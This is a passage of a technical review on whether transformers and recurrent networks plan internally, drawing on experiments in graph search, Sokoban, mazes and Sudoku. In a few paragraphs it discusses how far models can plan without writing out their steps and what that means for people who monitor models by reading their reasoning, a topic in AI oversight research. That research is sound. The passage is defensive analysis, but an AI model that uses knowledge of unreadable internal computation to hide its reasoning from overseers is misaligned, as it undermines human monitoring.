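A more direct approach is to train the model to write out a search before it answers. In _Beyond A*_, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of A* solving mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Each record lists the positions A* added to its candidates and those it had finished with, along with the cost so far and the estimated cost remaining, and ends with the solution. They trained other models to write only the solution.

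They then improved the smallest search-writing model by having it write 32 searches for each training puzzle. If the shortest one led to an optimal solution and was shorter than the original record, it replaced that record in the training data. After three rounds, the model, which they call Searchformer, used 26.8% fewer search steps than A* on the puzzles it solved optimally. This method is close to reinforcement learning because Searchformer learned from its own successes, although its targets were still written searches.

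| Sokoban model | Weights | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search, then solution | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solution only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Search, then solution | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solution only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Writing out the search helped the models find optimal solutions, but models that wrote only solutions did almost as well. Any planning by these solution-only models must have happened inside their forward passes. However, Lehnert and colleagues didn't examine their activations, and good heuristics might explain much of their success. In the comparable maze experiments, a model got credit if any of 64 attempts was optimal. If the same rule applied to Sokoban, a single attempt would succeed less often than the table suggests.

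In mazes, the written search made a much bigger difference, especially when the mazes were large or there were no more than 100,000 training examples. The drawback is that the record of a search can grow exponentially with the length of the solution, and some records were already much longer than the texts used to train language models at the time.

For star graphs, a much shorter record is enough. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the nodes from the goal back to the first step. After only about 20 training updates, all the fine-tuned Qwen models solved graphs of depth 20 almost perfectly. The small transformer also solved most graphs of this depth, but failed on those with ten arms.

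Writing out each step gives the model a target for that step, which makes the strategy easy to discover, and a separate forward pass, which makes it easy to execute. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues removed the written nodes one at a time during training, so that the small transformer had to do more of the tracing internally. On graphs with two arms, it learned to solve depth 6 in a single forward pass, although it couldn't learn depth 4 directly. With three or more arms, it still failed at depth 4. Teaching the strategy explicitly therefore solved the discovery problem only for the simplest graphs. On the others, the small network may have lacked the capacity to do the tracing internally.

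Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved how far ahead a transformer could look if it had the right weights. Their model writes out a depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise backtracks. Two layers are enough for this. With more layers, the model can also check before each move whether any neighbour leads to the goal within a fixed distance. For k ≥ 3 layers, they constructed a network with a horizon of

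L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Three layers can look 2 steps ahead, five layers 5 steps and eight layers 33. The horizon grows this fast for the same reason as in path merging.

The formula describes what a transformer can represent, since Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights themselves. The eight-layer transformer that Xu and colleagues trained learned to look only three steps ahead. Ma and Sojoudi proved a more limited result about learning. They showed that gradient descent can teach a two-layer model to write out a depth-first search, and that the model then works on every graph with the same number of nodes. The model looks no further than the current node's immediate neighbours, so it does all its searching in the text it writes.

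The proof also relies on carefully designed training examples and a first layer that already copies the preceding token. Next-token training discourages this copying in the analysis by Huang and colleagues. The two tasks differ, so copying might be easier to learn from written searches, but the proof does not show whether it is.

A model's written search can meet every condition for search even if the forward pass behind each token only looks up the next entry. Testing whether a model plans internally therefore requires preventing it from writing out its steps, as Xu and colleagues did. They found low limits on how deeply models can plan this way, and they argue that these limits help people who monitor language models by reading their reasoning, because a model that can't plan deeply internally has to write out any deep plan.

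The argument is reasonable for problems that a model was trained on only at one fixed depth and only with final answers. It is less reassuring for familiar kinds of problems, because ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many tasks. Training on a similar mixture enabled a six-layer transformer to look 20 steps ahead without writing out intermediate steps.

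## Training a transformer by reinforcement learning instead of imitation

Changing what a transformer has to imitate can make it look further ahead. Replacing imitation with reward in the same transformer tests more directly whether the training signal matters. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a transformer simple enough to analyse mathematically.

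### Learning a fixed map from examples

The task is to find paths through a directed graph that stays the same in training and testing. The model learns from example paths and never receives a list of edges. Each example gives the start, the goal and then the path itself, so "A E A B E" is a path from A to E through B. In the test, the model has to write a valid path between a start and a goal that were never paired in training.

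The main graph has 100 nodes, with an edge probability of 0.15. Wang and colleagues used about a fifth of the reachable node pairs for training and sampled ten paths for each pair by random walk. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on these paths. Starting from the resulting weights, they then continued training with either reinforcement learning or more supervised learning on the same paths.

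Their main results assume that the model's scores for the next node depend only on the goal and the current node. Its attention patterns support this, since most of the attention goes to the goal. Under this assumption, they proved that the optimal supervised model reproduces the frequencies in its data:

P(next = k | goal i, current j) = N(i, j, k) / Σ_k′ N(i, j, k′),

where N(i, j, k) is the number of times that a training path with goal i goes from j to k. If no training path with goal i leaves j, the sum is zero and the training data don't determine the output at all.

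Suppose that a graph has five nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, B→E, C→D and C→E, and that the training data consists of three copies of the path A→B→E and one copy of A→C→D.

| Goal | Current node | Next node in the training paths | Supervised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | B, three times | B |
| E | B | E, three times | E |
| E | C | None | Undetermined |
| D | A | C, once | C |
| D | C | D, once | D |

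A single edge leads from C to E, but the supervised model has only seen C on the way to D, a dead end. It has therefore learned nothing about where to go from C when the goal is E.

### What exploration adds

In the reward stage, the model writes its own path for a training pair and receives a reward R of 1 if the whole path is valid and 0 otherwise. Policy gradient, the basic method behind most reward training of language models, then uses the loss

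−R · Σ log P(next node),

where the sum runs over the steps of the path. An invalid path contributes nothing. A valid path contributes exactly what it would in supervised training. With this reward, policy gradient is therefore supervised training on the model's own correct paths, and any advantage has to come from the paths that the model discovers. (The DRC's update, by contrast, also learns from failures.)

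In the example, suppose the model has to go from A to E. It nearly always goes to B first, but 2% of the time it goes to C, where it picks each of the five nodes with equal probability. It therefore writes A→C→E in 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% of its attempts. Each time, the reward trains the model to choose E when it is at C and the goal is E. This fills the gap in the table, so the model can now solve the test problem of getting from C to E.

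This works only because supervised training left some probability on C. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would never go there with goal E, because no training path does. On any graph, such a model starting from a training pair could only retrace steps it had seen with that goal. Exploration relies on imperfect imitation, deliberate randomness or new pairs of start and goal.

In the experiments, further supervised training steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while policy gradient training raised it. The supervised model kept training on the same paths, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of reward from that of more varied data. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that supervised language models planned better on unfamiliar problems when the random walks in their training data explored more. Reward may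 therefore help mainly as a way to collect varied paths and discard the bad ones.

### How policy gradient loses alternatives

Policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but by the end the model produced only one path for each pair. Suppose two next nodes are equally good and each has a score of 0, so each has a probability of 50%. If the model samples the first and receives a reward, an update with a step size of 1 raises that node's score to 0.5 and lowers the other's to −0.5. The first node now has a probability of 73%, so the model will sample it more often, and the reward does not move the probabilities back toward 50%.

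Wang and colleagues proved that, once the model stops making mistakes, its expected distance from an even split between the correct moves never shrinks. They also found that accuracy on new pairs fell as the alternatives disappeared, presumably because the model was forgetting edges it no longer used. The usual remedy, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, preserved more of the alternatives but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

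Q-learning avoids the problem by treating each score as an estimate of future reward. It trains the score of a move towards the reward for that move plus the best score available afterwards. With a reward only for complete valid paths, this failed, and accuracy fell to almost zero. It worked when the model received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step along an edge that didn't exist. The score of moving from j to k with goal i, where k isn't the goal itself, then converges to

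A(j, k) + R(i, k) − 1,

where A(j, k) is 1 if there is an edge from j to k, and R(i, k) is 1 if i can be reached from k. In the example, with A as the current node and E as the goal, B and C both score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while D scores 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Both good moves keep the same score, so the model keeps both routes.

Q-learning also did significantly better than policy gradient on new pairs. But the learning algorithm isn't the only reason for the difference, because the step-by-step reward shows which edges exist and is therefore much more informative than a single reward for the whole path.

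Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. They treated the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks as the nodes of a graph. The supervised model learned some of the rarer moves poorly, although every move occurred in its data. Both reward methods learned the moves better, and Q-learning recovered nearly all of them. The researchers trained on every pair of arrangements, so this experiment tests how well the model learned the graph, not whether it could solve new problems.

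### From a stored graph to a new one

The formula for Q-learning also describes what the model has stored, which is in effect one table of edges and another of which nodes can reach which goals. It can choose a step just by looking up each candidate in both tables. It represents no later moves, so it has no plan, and its tables wouldn't apply to a different graph. The DRC, by contrast, has to work out a route on a board it wasn't trained on, and Saparov and colleagues' transformer has to compute reachability from the edges in its input. The theorems don't establish whether reward or supervision is better for teaching a network this kind of computation.

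For problems with a single correct answer, a short calculation suggests that reward has no advantage. Suppose that a model sees a new star graph and has to name only the first node of the path, a*. If π(a) is the probability that it gives to node a, the average policy-gradient update is

Σ_a π(a) R(a) ∇ log π(a) = π(a*) ∇ log π(a*).

When a problem has one step and one correct action, the expected reinforcement-learning update is the supervised update multiplied by the probability the model already assigns to that action. If the model guesses uniformly among five arms, the update has the same direction but is a fifth as large. Training on reward can help more when a problem has several steps or several solutions, because the model's choices then affect which situations it trains on.

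A model trained by reinforcement learning learns nothing if it never produces a correct answer. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on star graphs with ten arms and paths of ten nodes. Although the model could write out its reasoning, it never produced a correct path under any of four reinforcement-learning methods, including three that should have provided more detailed feedback or more varied attempts.

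The model did learn the hard graphs when half of the training data was graphs with five arms and five-node paths. Some other easier graphs did not help. After training with two-armed graphs, the model often checked only two arms before answering, and it solved graphs with two-node paths with a single lookup. A transformer trained by reward, like one trained by supervision, seems to need easier problems that require the same strategy as the hard ones.

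### Learning from rewards inside the context

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) studies a transformer that must navigate unfamiliar mazes. Its input is a record of an agent wandering through a maze, including any rewards it found, followed by a position from which the transformer must choose the best action. The weights stay fixed during this task, so everything the transformer learns about the maze is in its activations. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. However, Fang and Rajan trained the weights by supervision, using optimal actions as targets, so their results don't show what training by reward produces.

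The three-layer model could often find its way back to the reward after seeing it only once. On 5×5 grids, it took shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. It also learned to navigate branching mazes with 127 positions.

Fang and Rajan tested whether the transformer used either of two standard strategies, model-free or model-based. A model-free agent would rely on the value of each position, but in the branching mazes they could decode values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. A model-based planner would need to retrieve the positions between itself and the goal when it makes a decision, but the transformer could still decide correctly when they blocked its attention to those positions. They concluded that its strategy was neither model-free nor model-based in the usual sense.

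On the grids, the model seems to arrange the positions on an internal map, calculate the angle to the goal and move in that direction. In the branching mazes, it appears to work backward from the goal and mark the remembered moves that lie on the path from the entrance. To choose a move, it looks for a marked one at its current position and, if there isn't one, heads back toward the entrance. Restricting the last layer's attention to memories of the current position did no harm, unless those memories lay off the marked path when the agent was on it.

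The grid strategy involves no plan, much like the learned distances that Cohen and colleagues proposed for shortest paths. The maze strategy comes closer to planning than Fang and Rajan's conclusion suggests, because the marked moves form a route that the model works out before it has to act. Fang and Rajan looked for the route only at the moment of decision, so their test would miss one that the model had already stored. But as in Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, the model has no alternatives to compare.

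### Reward-trained models that write out their search

Most transformers that learn from reward are language models, which can write intermediate text before they answer. Rewarding the final answer reinforces whatever text tends to lead to it. A model can therefore become much better at planning problems without forming any more of the plan within a single forward pass.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple task in which a model receives the edges of two separate chains and a starting node, and has to name the last node of that node's chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for every chain length in a single step, but a one-layer transformer can do it by writing out the nodes in order. The paper proves that rewarding only the final answer leads the transformer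 to this method, given a slight initial tendency to move forward along the chain. The training data must include problems that start near the end of the chain. Without them, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time exponential in the length of the chain.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to solve systems of equations showed a similar pattern. Training only on the hardest problems gave 52.9% accuracy on those problems, while training on a mixture of difficulties gave 96.2%. On a simpler version of the task, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the equations back from the unknown and then calculated forward. Reward had taught the model an efficient procedure, but the model carried it out in the text it generated.

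An agent can also search by acting. In Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, a transformer explores a new tree in every episode, sees only the node it has reached and receives a reward only at the goal. One attention head learns to track which branches the agent has tried and another learns to detect dead ends, which together produce a depth-first search. After training on trees of depth one and then two, the transformer also succeeds on deeper ones. This requires much more than storing one graph, but the agent searches by moving through the tree and couldn't have planned a route in advance, because the tree is hidden.

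Knowing how much a model could compute without writing helps distinguish internal planning from written planning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this by the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot change, because it depends on the architecture and on how people train and run the model. Reward can teach a language model to use its existing layers better, but it can't add layers. If the model starts to solve deeper problems, we can't tell from its score alone whether it is using its layers better or writing down more of the work.

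In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses, and looked for changes inside the models. The trained models chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models answering in the same format. After training, activations in a middle layer of the best model separated boards much more clearly by how far the game had progressed. A statistic measuring this separation rose from 274 to 2,330. The same statistic rose only from 82 to 194 when boards were grouped by strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent.

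Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to make better use of information already explicit in the prompt. That is plausible, but the statistic measures how far a concept dominates the representation, and a model could use a weakly represented threat to choose its move, or work out the threat in the reasoning it writes first. Their more direct evidence is that the models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time on boards that were rotations or reflections of each other. A player that reliably worked out the consequences of its moves should be able to do better.

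Two more studies give little reason to think that reward creates long internal plans. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that training on mathematics mainly makes a model more likely to produce formatting such as step breaks and answer markers, and that the internal changes are concentrated in its late layers. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) considers it unlikely that language models work out a whole line of reasoning before writing it.

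Comparing the same model with and without written reasoning shows more directly what the text contributes. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 11 models on questions about planning problems. Written reasoning helped the models judge whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly helped them judge whether a goal was reachable. The models also computed some information that their answers did not reflect. A probe on their activations classified proposed answers as valid or invalid with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements.

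These models were already trained, so the comparison doesn't show which part of their training was responsible. Finding out would require training two copies of a transformer on the same new problems, one by reward and one by supervision, and letting both write only the answer. The Looped Actor of Rusch and colleagues meets part of this requirement because it learns Sokoban from reward and cannot write out intermediate steps.

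## Training a recurrent network by supervision instead of reward

The DRC might plan because it learned from reward, or recurrence might be enough. Supervised recurrent networks help separate these explanations because they repeat their computation as the DRC does but learn from correct answers. Most of the evidence comes from mazes and Sudoku, where the network sees the whole puzzle and has to output the whole solution.

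A maze solver trained by supervision learns to output the correct route, so finding a route in its activations mostly confirms that training worked. This is weaker evidence of planning than the same finding would be in an agent trained by reward. How the network finds the route is a more interesting question.

### Solving larger mazes with more iterations

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained a convolutional network on pictures of 50,000 mazes, each 9×9 squares. The network applies the same four layers repeatedly, then labels each pixel as on or off the shortest path. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

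After training with 20 iterations, the network solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes. Running it for five more iterations, without further training, raised this to over 70%. Networks with separate weights for every layer did worse at each depth compared (22.5% against 29.7% at 44 layers), and they cannot be run for extra iterations. More iterations did not help on mazes of the training size, but the networks already solved over 97% of those.

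The answer could also get worse with more iterations. In one example, the output showed two routes leaving the start after four iterations and the correct path after seven, but by the ninth a few pixels had flipped. Schwarzschild and colleagues worked around this by using the output from the iteration with the highest confidence.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this decay overthinking and found two changes that prevent it. One is to feed the original maze back in at every iteration:

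φ_n = r(φ_{n−1}, x),

where φ_n is the network's state after n iterations, x is the maze and r is the repeated block. In the earlier design, r received only φ_{n−1}, so the network could not recover anything about the maze that its state had lost.

An example with a single number as the state shows why it helps to add the input at every iteration. Suppose each iteration halves the state and adds the input, so h_new = 0.5h + x. If x is 4, the state approaches 8 wherever it starts: from 0 it goes to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, and from 20 it goes to 14, 11 and 9.5. If each iteration only halved the state, it would approach 0 for every puzzle, and if each iteration copied the state unchanged, any error would remain.

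*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in language models that repeat their layers. Three models that re-feed the input settled into a stable cycle of states, while Ouro, which doesn't, kept drifting. But untrained networks with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps were unstable even when they re-fed the input.

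Bansal and colleagues' other change, progressive training, stops the network from learning steps that work only at a particular iteration. They run the network for a random number of iterations, treat the result as a new starting point, and train it to reach the solution after a further random number. The full loss is

L = (1 − α) L_full + α L_progressive,

where L_full comes from an ordinary run of 30 iterations and α sets the balance. The network therefore has to learn an operation that improves a partial solution whenever it is applied.

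Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with both changes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Networks with re-feeding alone solved 83%, and every network without it failed. The best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 squares in about 2,000 iterations. Of the 26 failures, 20 had just one wrong pixel.

These networks can also recover from interference. When Bansal and colleagues erased the state after 50 iterations, the network rebuilt its solution. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze in its input. The DRC similarly recomputes a route once researchers stop steering it.

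However, a simple local rule could produce all of this behaviour. The generator carves these mazes without loops, so only one route joins any two squares. A network could solve them by repeatedly blocking dead ends, which are open squares, other than the start and goal, with only one open neighbour. Once no dead ends remain, the open squares are the route. Larger mazes would need more iterations, and further iterations after the maze is solved would change nothing. The DRC's negative values also spread back from dead ends, but the DRC extends candidate routes as well, which this rule would not require.

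### Newer recurrent solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released in 2025, uses two four-layer transformers, each with its own state. It updates a low-level state z_L twice and then a high-level state z_H once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the embedded puzzle, so HRM also receives its input repeatedly. Two such cycles make a segment, and the model runs up to 16 segments per puzzle. A full run passes through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers, although HRM has only 27 million weights. Training compares the output with the correct solution after every segment. HRM uses Q-learning to learn when to stop, so its training isn't purely supervised.

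The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces both transformers with one two-layer network, which updates a working state several times and then an answer state. Both models learn from 1,000 mazes of 30×30 squares, and TRM also learns from rotated and reflected copies. TRM's code rotated or reflected each solution along with its maze. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) found that the resulting path was often not the one that the test would count as correct, because these mazes can have several shortest paths. With recomputed solutions and a slightly different training recipe, TRM's best score was 94.5%, compared with the published 85.3%.

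Glass and colleagues also built a version with a single state. Some of its channels change quickly and others average the network's output over many updates, and only the slow ones determine the answer. It did about as well as TRM on mazes, with 94.2%. On Sudoku, it improved when it had more segments than the 16 it had trained with:

| Segments | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
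| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

This is the closest counterpart to the DRC's thinking steps, because the puzzles stay the same size and only the computing time changes.

Mazes seem to need much less refinement. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports that HRM drew a valid path in 24.7% of mazes after the first segment, 88.7% after the second and about 93% by the end. Each segment contains 24 layers, so HRM had solved most of the mazes after 48 layers.

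In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) studied how information spreads during these updates. They added noise to the activations for one maze square and measured how much of the change stayed within one step along the path. In TRM's answer state, 58% of the change stayed within that distance during a cycle, but only 3.9% did once the disturbance had passed to a later cycle, close to the 2.6% expected by chance. TRM may therefore build its route from local updates, somewhat as the DRC does, even though attention could link distant squares directly. However, this test measures only how far an effect spreads, so it cannot establish what the network computes.

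The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), from the company Sakana AI, works differently. Each artificial neuron has a record of its own recent activity and a small network of its own that turns this record into its next activity. The model reads its answer from how pairs of neurons vary together:

S_ij ∝ Σ_τ e^{−r_ij(t−τ)} z_i^τ z_j^τ,

where z_i^τ is the activity of neuron i at internal step τ, t is the current step, and r_ij controls how quickly older activity loses its influence.

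Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Memory Machines*, added a long-term memory to the CTM and tested both designs on 39×39 mazes. The models had 50 internal steps to work out a route of 100 actions, and every action had to be right. The CTM solved 37.4% of mazes on average and the Continuous Memory Machine (CMM) 61.6%, but the averages hide enormous differences between training runs:

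| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM | 18.2% | 82.0% | 12.0% | 37.4% |
| CMM | 71.3% | 22.8% | 90.7% | 61.6% |

It's hard to say that the CMM is better, given three runs each and this much overlap. The long-term memory probably didn't cause any improvement either, because on mazes the model directed the relevant attention to a blank slot instead. Recurrence alone is not enough for this task, since an LSTM solved only 2.7% of the mazes.

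Regan and colleagues also found that the CMM's attention moves along the path through the maze, as if tracing a route. The training encourages this pattern. The loss covers only the part of the route that the model already gets right and the next 25 actions, so the model learns routes from the start outward. Without an intervention, we can't tell from the attention pattern whether the model is choosing a route or reading out one it has already found.

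### Recurrence, depth and hierarchy

To find out which part of HRM's design matters, Rodrigues and Kang compared it with four networks of similar size on very hard Sudokus. Each figure is for the network's best checkpoint:

| Network | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Recurrent transformer with one state | 51.4% |
| Universal Transformer, also with one state | 48.4% |
| Transformer run once | 0.4% |
| GRU, which reads the puzzle once, cell by cell | 0.0% |

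HRM did slightly worse than the recurrent transformer, so its hierarchy brings no clear benefit here. The advantage over the one-pass networks is large, but it could come from greater depth rather than recurrence, because the recurrent transformer applies its eight layers 16 times while the plain transformer applies its eight layers once.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) separates recurrence from reward by training a recurrent network with supervision on a simpler task. The model receives the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and has to name the node a given number of steps ahead. A four-layer block applied eight times learned the task in all five training runs. A transformer with 32 separate layers failed in every run at the same learning rate but succeeded in four of five at a lower one. Repeating the same weights seems to make a step-by-step method easier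 to learn, though an ordinary transformer of the same depth can also learn the task.

In the looped model, the nodes along the ring became decodable in order, roughly one per iteration, although the training targets included only the final answer. When the model had fewer iterations than steps, it completed several steps per iteration. In the 32-layer transformer, the intermediate nodes became decodable only in the last few layers.

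Sesodia and colleagues then tested whether the looped model uses these intermediate nodes. Partway through a run, they replaced the model's state with the state from another run on the same ring that had started at a different node. The model finished the other run's walk. In two of three training runs, it gave the other walk's answer every time if the swap came after the second iteration.

This is good causal evidence that a supervised looped transformer carries intermediate results from one iteration to the next. But when the copied state came from a different ring, only one of five models continued from the copied node along the new ring's links. The other four may have carried over more than their current position. The task also has no alternatives to compare, because each node has only one successor.

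### Information that can be read but may not be used

Rodrigues and Kang found less evidence that HRM uses what their probes can read. Linear probes on its states predicted whether a Sudoku digit broke a rule with about 88% accuracy. To test whether HRM relies on this information, they removed the probe's direction from the state:

z' = z − (z·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. If z is (3, 5) and ŵ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 5). Removing the probe directions affected performance no more than removing random directions did, on both Sudoku and mazes.

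They conclude that these directions have no special causal role. That seems right, but HRM may still use the information. In the small example, the second activation might carry the same information as the first, and the edit would leave the second intact. A stronger test would be to train a new probe after each removal and continue until no probe could decode the information. The DRC experiments instead tested whether adding a direction would make the agent follow a new route.

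Some of the probes were also hardly better than a constant guess. One predicted with 82.5% accuracy whether each Sudoku digit was correct, but HRM gets about 82% of cells right, so always answering "correct" would do nearly as well. Another predicted with 95.7% accuracy whether HRM had drawn a valid maze path, but about 92% of the paths were valid. It's not surprising that removing the directions these probes found has little effect.

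Rodrigues and Kang also trained sparse autoencoders on HRM's states. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. The same removals lowered the share of valid maze paths by 3.0 and 3.4 points, respectively. Rodrigues and Kang infer that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state.

Both edits replace HRM's state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, and a simpler explanation could be that this replacement causes most of the damage. In the dictionary examined, nearly 90% of the features were never active or were active less than 0.1% of the time, so removing 50 random ones should usually change very little. Running HRM on the reconstruction with no features removed would show how much of the damage comes from removing features.

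Replacing an entire state had much larger effects. When Rodrigues and Kang inserted the high-level state from another Sudoku, cell accuracy fell by more than 60 points, and HRM overwrote some of the given digits with ones that suited the other puzzle. In mazes, inserting another maze's low-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. HRM therefore depends on its state but, unlike Bansal and colleagues' networks, doesn't recover from a wrong one, even though it also re-reads the puzzle.

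### Reasoning or guessing

In January 2026, Ren and Liu asked in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* whether HRM works towards a solution at all. According to Rodrigues and Kang, the paper argues that HRM is a structured guesser. Its state can settle at a stable point that represents a wrong answer, and combining answers from several runs improves its Sudoku accuracy.

Rodrigues and Kang's own measurements fit this only partly. They tracked HRM's high-level state on 200 Sudokus, 93 of which HRM solved. The state settled in the solved puzzles, where the size of each update fell from about 3.0 to 0.09, but kept changing in the failed ones. So at least some failures seem to involve no stable answer, right or wrong.

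Guessing and planning can overlap, because a network that guesses an answer, detects a mistake and guesses again is doing a crude form of search. TRM has part of this ability, since one of its outputs predicts whether its current answer is correct. Glass and colleagues report that a later version, which makes many noisy attempts and uses this output to choose among them, solves 98.75% of the hard Sudokus, compared with 87.4% for the original TRM. The model can therefore often recognise a correct answer that a single run would have missed. But people designed the procedure that generates and compares the attempts. Within a single run, the prediction only helps decide when to stop, and there is no direct evidence that it guides the next revision.

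### Comparison with the DRC

Supervision can clearly teach a recurrent network a method that keeps working when the network runs for longer. The maze solvers of Bansal and colleagues do this better than the DRC, which failed the larger zig-zag levels however long it paused. But improving with more iterations is weaker evidence of planning in mazes than in Sokoban. A maze solver can redraw the whole route at every iteration without penalty, so it has no equivalent of a hasty push. Extra iterations would also help a network that blocks dead ends just as much as one that compares routes.

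The causal evidence is also incomplete, because none of these maze studies includes an edit comparable to the one Bush and colleagues used to steer the DRC onto a longer route. Rodrigues and Kang measured how often a swapped state spoiled the path, which doesn't show whether HRM drew the other maze's route instead. Sesodia and colleagues did redirect their model, but on a task with no alternatives to choose between. A better test would use mazes with two open routes, edit the state to favour the longer one, and check whether the network completes it.

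Even then, these networks would differ from the DRC in architecture and task. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers could apply the same probes and edits to the DRC that Guez and colleagues trained to imitate an expert. If that network formed and changed planned routes that steered its behaviour, as the reward-trained agent does, reward would not be necessary for internal planning in that architecture.

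## Comparing architectures under the same reinforcement learning

Researchers can test how much the architecture matters by changing the network while keeping the reward and the puzzle fixed. Most of these comparisons use Sokoban, and the agents differ in whether they have memory, how many layers they have and whether they reuse those layers. Few of the comparisons examine the agents' plans as closely as the work on the DRC did, so they provide better evidence about which networks play well than about which ones plan.

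### Agents without memory

The simplest way to remove recurrence is to train a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with 3.07 million weights alongside their DRC(3,3), which has 1.29 million, and measured the share of levels that each solved:

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
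| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

The ResNet nearly caught up with the DRC on unfiltered levels but stayed 17 points behind on medium levels. After 2 billion steps, it solved fewer medium levels than the DRC had after 500 million. Some of this gap may arise because Guez and colleagues chose medium levels that a small DRC without memory had failed to solve. The ResNet may also just learn slowly, since its score on medium levels was still rising by about ten points with each doubling of training.

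Probes could decode a plan from both this ResNet and Bush and colleagues' 24-block ResNet. In the 24-block network, successive blocks revise the plan, as successive ticks do in the DRC. In one level, the plan in the early blocks assigns two boxes to the same target. In later blocks, one of them is assigned to a target further away because the other box has no alternative target. Bush and colleagues show how the plan develops in four levels, and by the tenth block it would work in two of them but not in the others.

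The researchers needed edits four times as strong to redirect this ResNet as to redirect the DRC. In the ResNet's later blocks, edits to the agent's path worked better than edits to a box's route, which fits the idea that the network plans the boxes' routes first and the agent's path afterwards.

An agent can therefore form a plan that guides its behaviour without recurrence, but it needs recurrence to benefit from pausing and pacing, because a ResNet gains nothing from seeing the same board again.

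### DRCs of other shapes

The smallest DRC has one layer and runs it once per move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this DRC(1,1) still has a plan, with a probe for box directions reaching an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe predicted the next few pushes well but was worse at distant ones than the probe on DRC(3,3). The plan became longer and more accurate when the agent had to wait. The agent also paced in cycles, and thinking steps removed about 60% of the early ones, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). One layer run once per move is evidently enough for these behaviours, as long as the agent can carry its state from one move to the next.

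Bush and colleagues' other two variants are DRC(9,1), which has nine separate layers, and DRC(1,9), which repeats one layer nine times. Both apply nine layers per move, so five thinking steps give each of them 45 additional layer applications. After the pause, DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more of the medium levels, while DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8% more. If the researchers used 1,000 levels, as they did for their main agent, 0.8% is eight levels and could easily be due to chance.

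The one-layer network was the weaker player, so it had more failures left to correct, and its plan became more accurate during the pause. It therefore probably fails for reasons that more time can't fix, such as having too few weights to represent all the ways boxes can obstruct each other. Repeating a layer gives a network more computation without adding weights.

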